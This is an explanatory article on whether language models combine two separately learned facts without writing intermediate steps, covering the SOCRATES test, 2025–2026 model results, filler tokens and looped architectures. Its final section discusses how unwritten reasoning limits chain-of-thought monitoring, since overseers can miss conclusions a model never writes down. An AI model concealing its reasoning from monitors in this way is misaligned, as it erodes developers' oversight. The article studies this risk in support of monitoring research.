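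The first change occurred in about 70 per cent of cases, the second in 60 per cent, and both in about 40 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if each were a coin toss. For up to 23 per cent of question types, both occurred more than 80 per cent of the time. Larger models showed the first change more often, but not the second. Any increase counted, however slight, so the results show that a route through the bridge entity exists, but not that the models' answers usually come from it.

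In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) checked an existing set of two-hop questions about celebrities against Dolma, a public training corpus. For 85 per cent of the questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document. For questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, the figure was 100 per cent.

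### A test without shared documents

The SOCRATES test uses facts from Wikidata with four kinds of bridge entity: countries, cities, universities and years. It began with about 100,000 questions. A question was kept only if no document in six public corpora, which total 4.8 billion documents, contained both the first entity and the answer under any of their listed names. About 32,000 questions passed, and thinning out the questions about years left 7,232.

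They also dropped a question if GPT-3.5 or Claude 3 Haiku could guess the country from the university's name alone, as with the University of Washington. They ran each question with the first entity deleted, so that it asked only for the anthem of "the country". If a model still gave the right answer, it was probably guessing, so they left that question out of the model's score. They also left out a question if the model wrote the bridge entity before its answer.

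The resulting score, latent composability, is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly without writing the intermediate step, counting only questions for which it can recall both single facts. The table gives this score for the two best of 41 models.

| Model | All questions | Country as bridge | Year as bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4 | 82.6 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 | 84.5 | 5.7 |

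With written reasoning, GPT-4o's overall score rose to 92.8 per cent, and most of the difference between country and year questions disappeared. The low overall scores mostly reflect the mix of questions, because 6,975 of the 7,232 have a year as the bridge. The same models would have looked very capable on a test made up mainly of country questions. Shortcuts also affect the scores, as models scored about three times as high on average on a similar set of questions without the filters.

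The developers of most of these models don't publish their training text, so the six corpora are only a substitute for it. To address this, Yang and colleagues searched Google for the first entity and answer of each country question, and removed the question if any page contained both. For the five models with enough questions left, the score fell by an average of only 3 per cent of its value. Pages containing both the first entity and the answer are therefore unlikely to explain the models' success on country questions.

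A model might still link a university to Cambodia's anthem through a looser association, without identifying the country. One page may mention the university and Phnom Penh, and another may mention Phnom Penh and the anthem. The model would still be combining separate texts, but not by looking up one fact and then the other.

OLMo gives the cleanest evidence, because its developers publish every training sequence in order. Yang and colleagues found 110 questions whose first entity and answer never appeared in the same sequence, and for which the 7-billion-parameter version had learned both facts at some stage and did not seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point in training, and for 12 of those it had learned both facts beforehand. Thirteen is a small number, but the two facts behind each of these answers must have come from separate training examples.

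### Why countries work better than years

The first step, identifying the bridge entity, seems to fail more often when that entity is a year. Yang and colleagues took the vectors that Mistral 7B computed for descriptions such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" and inserted them into another prompt that makes the model write out the entity a vector represents. The model wrote the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year.

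They suggest this is because pretraining text more often combines facts through countries, but they had not tested that explanation. An article about an athlete might mention both a birthplace and the anthem played at a medal ceremony, but few texts connect an athlete's birth year with that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) provides some support from controlled pretraining. Some people in the training text appeared in combined facts, such as when somebody's closest friend was born, and others only in single facts. Even when the models recalled 97 per cent of the single facts, they still failed to combine them. The researchers also added combined facts to the training text, trying nine ways of writing them. This helped with new questions about the people in those facts, but never with questions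 about anyone else.

This agrees with results from the small networks, including those of Zhang and colleagues, that could use a fact as a second step only if they had already used it that way in training. If large models work similarly, success with countries may not extend to an obscure bridge entity like Norvik Glass.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

By January 2026, the best models could often join facts that have little to do with each other. A set of questions from that month links such facts through numbers, as in "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Mozart died?" (Mozart died at 35, and element 35 is bromine.) Longer questions add steps, such as finding who won an award in the year 1900 plus some number and then giving that person's birthday. The table gives the percentage of questions that models answered correctly without writing out steps.

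| Model | Two facts | Two facts, with filler | Three facts | Three facts, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7 per cent of the two-fact questions. No model did much better than chance with four facts.

The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. These numbers contain no useful information, but each extra token gives the network another position at which to compute before it answers. Filler adds no layers, so it can't lengthen the longest possible chain of lookups. It may give the network more chances to retrieve a fact and put it where a later layer can use it. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. The network processes the start of the first copy without access to the end of the question, but it can use the whole question from the first word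 of the second copy.

Missing knowledge was not the main obstacle, at least for Claude Opus 4.5. It correctly answered 99.7 per cent of the single-fact questions, and 96.8 per cent of the combined ones when it could reason in writing. It answered all the two-fact and three-fact questions correctly without writing any steps when the prompt contained lists of the relevant facts and repeated the question. It did worse than Opus 4 when it had to recall the facts from memory.

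Gemini's scores are less certain because users can't switch off its reasoning. Any response that came with reasoning counted as wrong. The software might not have reported all reasoning, but a 20-token limit left little room for it, and Gemini's near-chance results with four facts also make unreported reasoning unlikely.

The questions only partly rule out the possibility that a model saw both facts in the same training example. Only arithmetic connects Mozart with bromine, so a text would rarely mention both. Guessing is also a poor strategy, since always giving the most common answer would score under 5 per cent. But the test relied on choosing unrelated facts, without a corpus search like the one used for SOCRATES. Some questions also join more closely related facts, such as the motto of the 35th state to join the United States. An encyclopaedia article on West Virginia gives both its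 order of admission and its motto, so a model could have learned the pair from one training example. The percentages may therefore overstate how often the models combined separately learned facts, though shared examples are unlikely to explain most of the successes.

Models combined facts much more easily when they could look up each one independently. When the facts were two numbers to be added, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89 per cent of the time and Opus 4.5 86 per cent. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, which adds a lookup that depends on the sum, their scores fell to 36 and 7 per cent.

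OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, can follow longer chains. In one group of questions, the answer is always the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. Belgrade's airport is named after this inventor, and the questions differ in how they identify Belgrade. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

| How the question identifies Belgrade | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
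|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so the table shows how consistent the models are on four questions, not how well they would do on such questions in general. On a wider set of 24 prompts, Astra never did worse than Sol. Astra may also have skipped some steps, since many texts mention Einstein, Ulm and the Danube together, though hardly any text would connect the length of an inventor's surname with a chemical element.

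Astra reportedly runs text through some of its layers more than once, a method that helped some small networks with the second lookup, but looping alone may not be enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained small networks to predict every token of their training text, as language models do, rather than only the answers to questions. A plain looped network and DiscoLoop then both answered almost none of the two-hop questions whose bridge entity had appeared in no two-hop training example, although DiscoLoop had achieved near-perfect results in the experiments by Fu and colleagues. Zhang and Chen's own looped design passes the bridge entity to the second loop as a token's input vector. Two of its three versions succeeded almost completely when trained only on answers. When the design was trained on every token, its accuracy rose and then declined,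 although the network could still recall both facts.

General improvement may explain part of Astra's gain. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., OpenAI, 2026) found that models with lower perplexity reason better without written steps, and that some architecture changes also help. It is unclear how much each contributed to Astra's answers.

### Writing the facts down first

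When a model writes "Ilse Brandt works for Norvik Glass" before it answers the two-hop question, it can recall the two facts one at a time, because the company's name is now in the context window.

Just telling a model to reason more carefully does not have this effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 6.1 per cent when Yang and colleagues told it to think step by step without writing anything and hinted that it should work out the birth year first. When it did write out its reasoning and failed, it had written the wrong bridge entity in 96 per cent of cases.

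Writing out the first fact before answering helps only if the model gets that fact right. A model that never learned who employs Ilse Brandt may write down an invented company and then give that company's location. Writing facts out also may not help with questions that require reversing a fact, such as "Who works for a company in Tromsø?"

For facts that a model probably learned in training, a user can ask for the intermediate fact first, with a prompt such as "Name Ilse Brandt's employer, then say where that company is based." An explanation that follows the answer cannot improve it. Many current models reason in writing by default, so the order matters mostly when reasoning is off or the user insists on an immediate reply. Repeating the question can help in those cases. With five copies of the question and no worked examples, Opus 4.5's accuracy on sums of two facts rose from 65 to 85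 per cent.

For private, recent or obscure facts, putting both texts in the prompt is safer. The model then doesn't have to recall the facts, and the user can check the answer against the texts.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers also read a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) defends this practice on the grounds that an ordinary Transformer can return a result from its top layer to the bottom only as a written token, so any sufficiently long chain of reasoning must pass through the text. Two-hop questions help to show how long a chain must be before it has to be written out. Balesni and colleagues point out that if models were fundamentally unable to join even two facts without writing, many complex tasks would probably require written steps too.

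Astra's results greatly weaken that reassurance. If a model really is looped, it can also pass results from upper layers back to lower ones without writing them down, though only as many times as it loops. Even a model that writes its reasoning may leave steps out. Allen-Zhu notes that a model that can take two hops per written step could in principle reason twice as deeply in the same number of written steps. Pachocki and colleagues expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, although they call their measures of monitorability imperfect proxies.

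Tests that exclude facts that appear together in training text may also understate the problem. Someone reading a model's reasoning will miss a harmful conclusion the model reaches without writing anything, whether it combined two facts or recalled the conclusion from a single document. The facts needed for a real task are more likely than Mozart and bromine to appear together in training text, so a model may need fewer unwritten steps for that task than for these questions.
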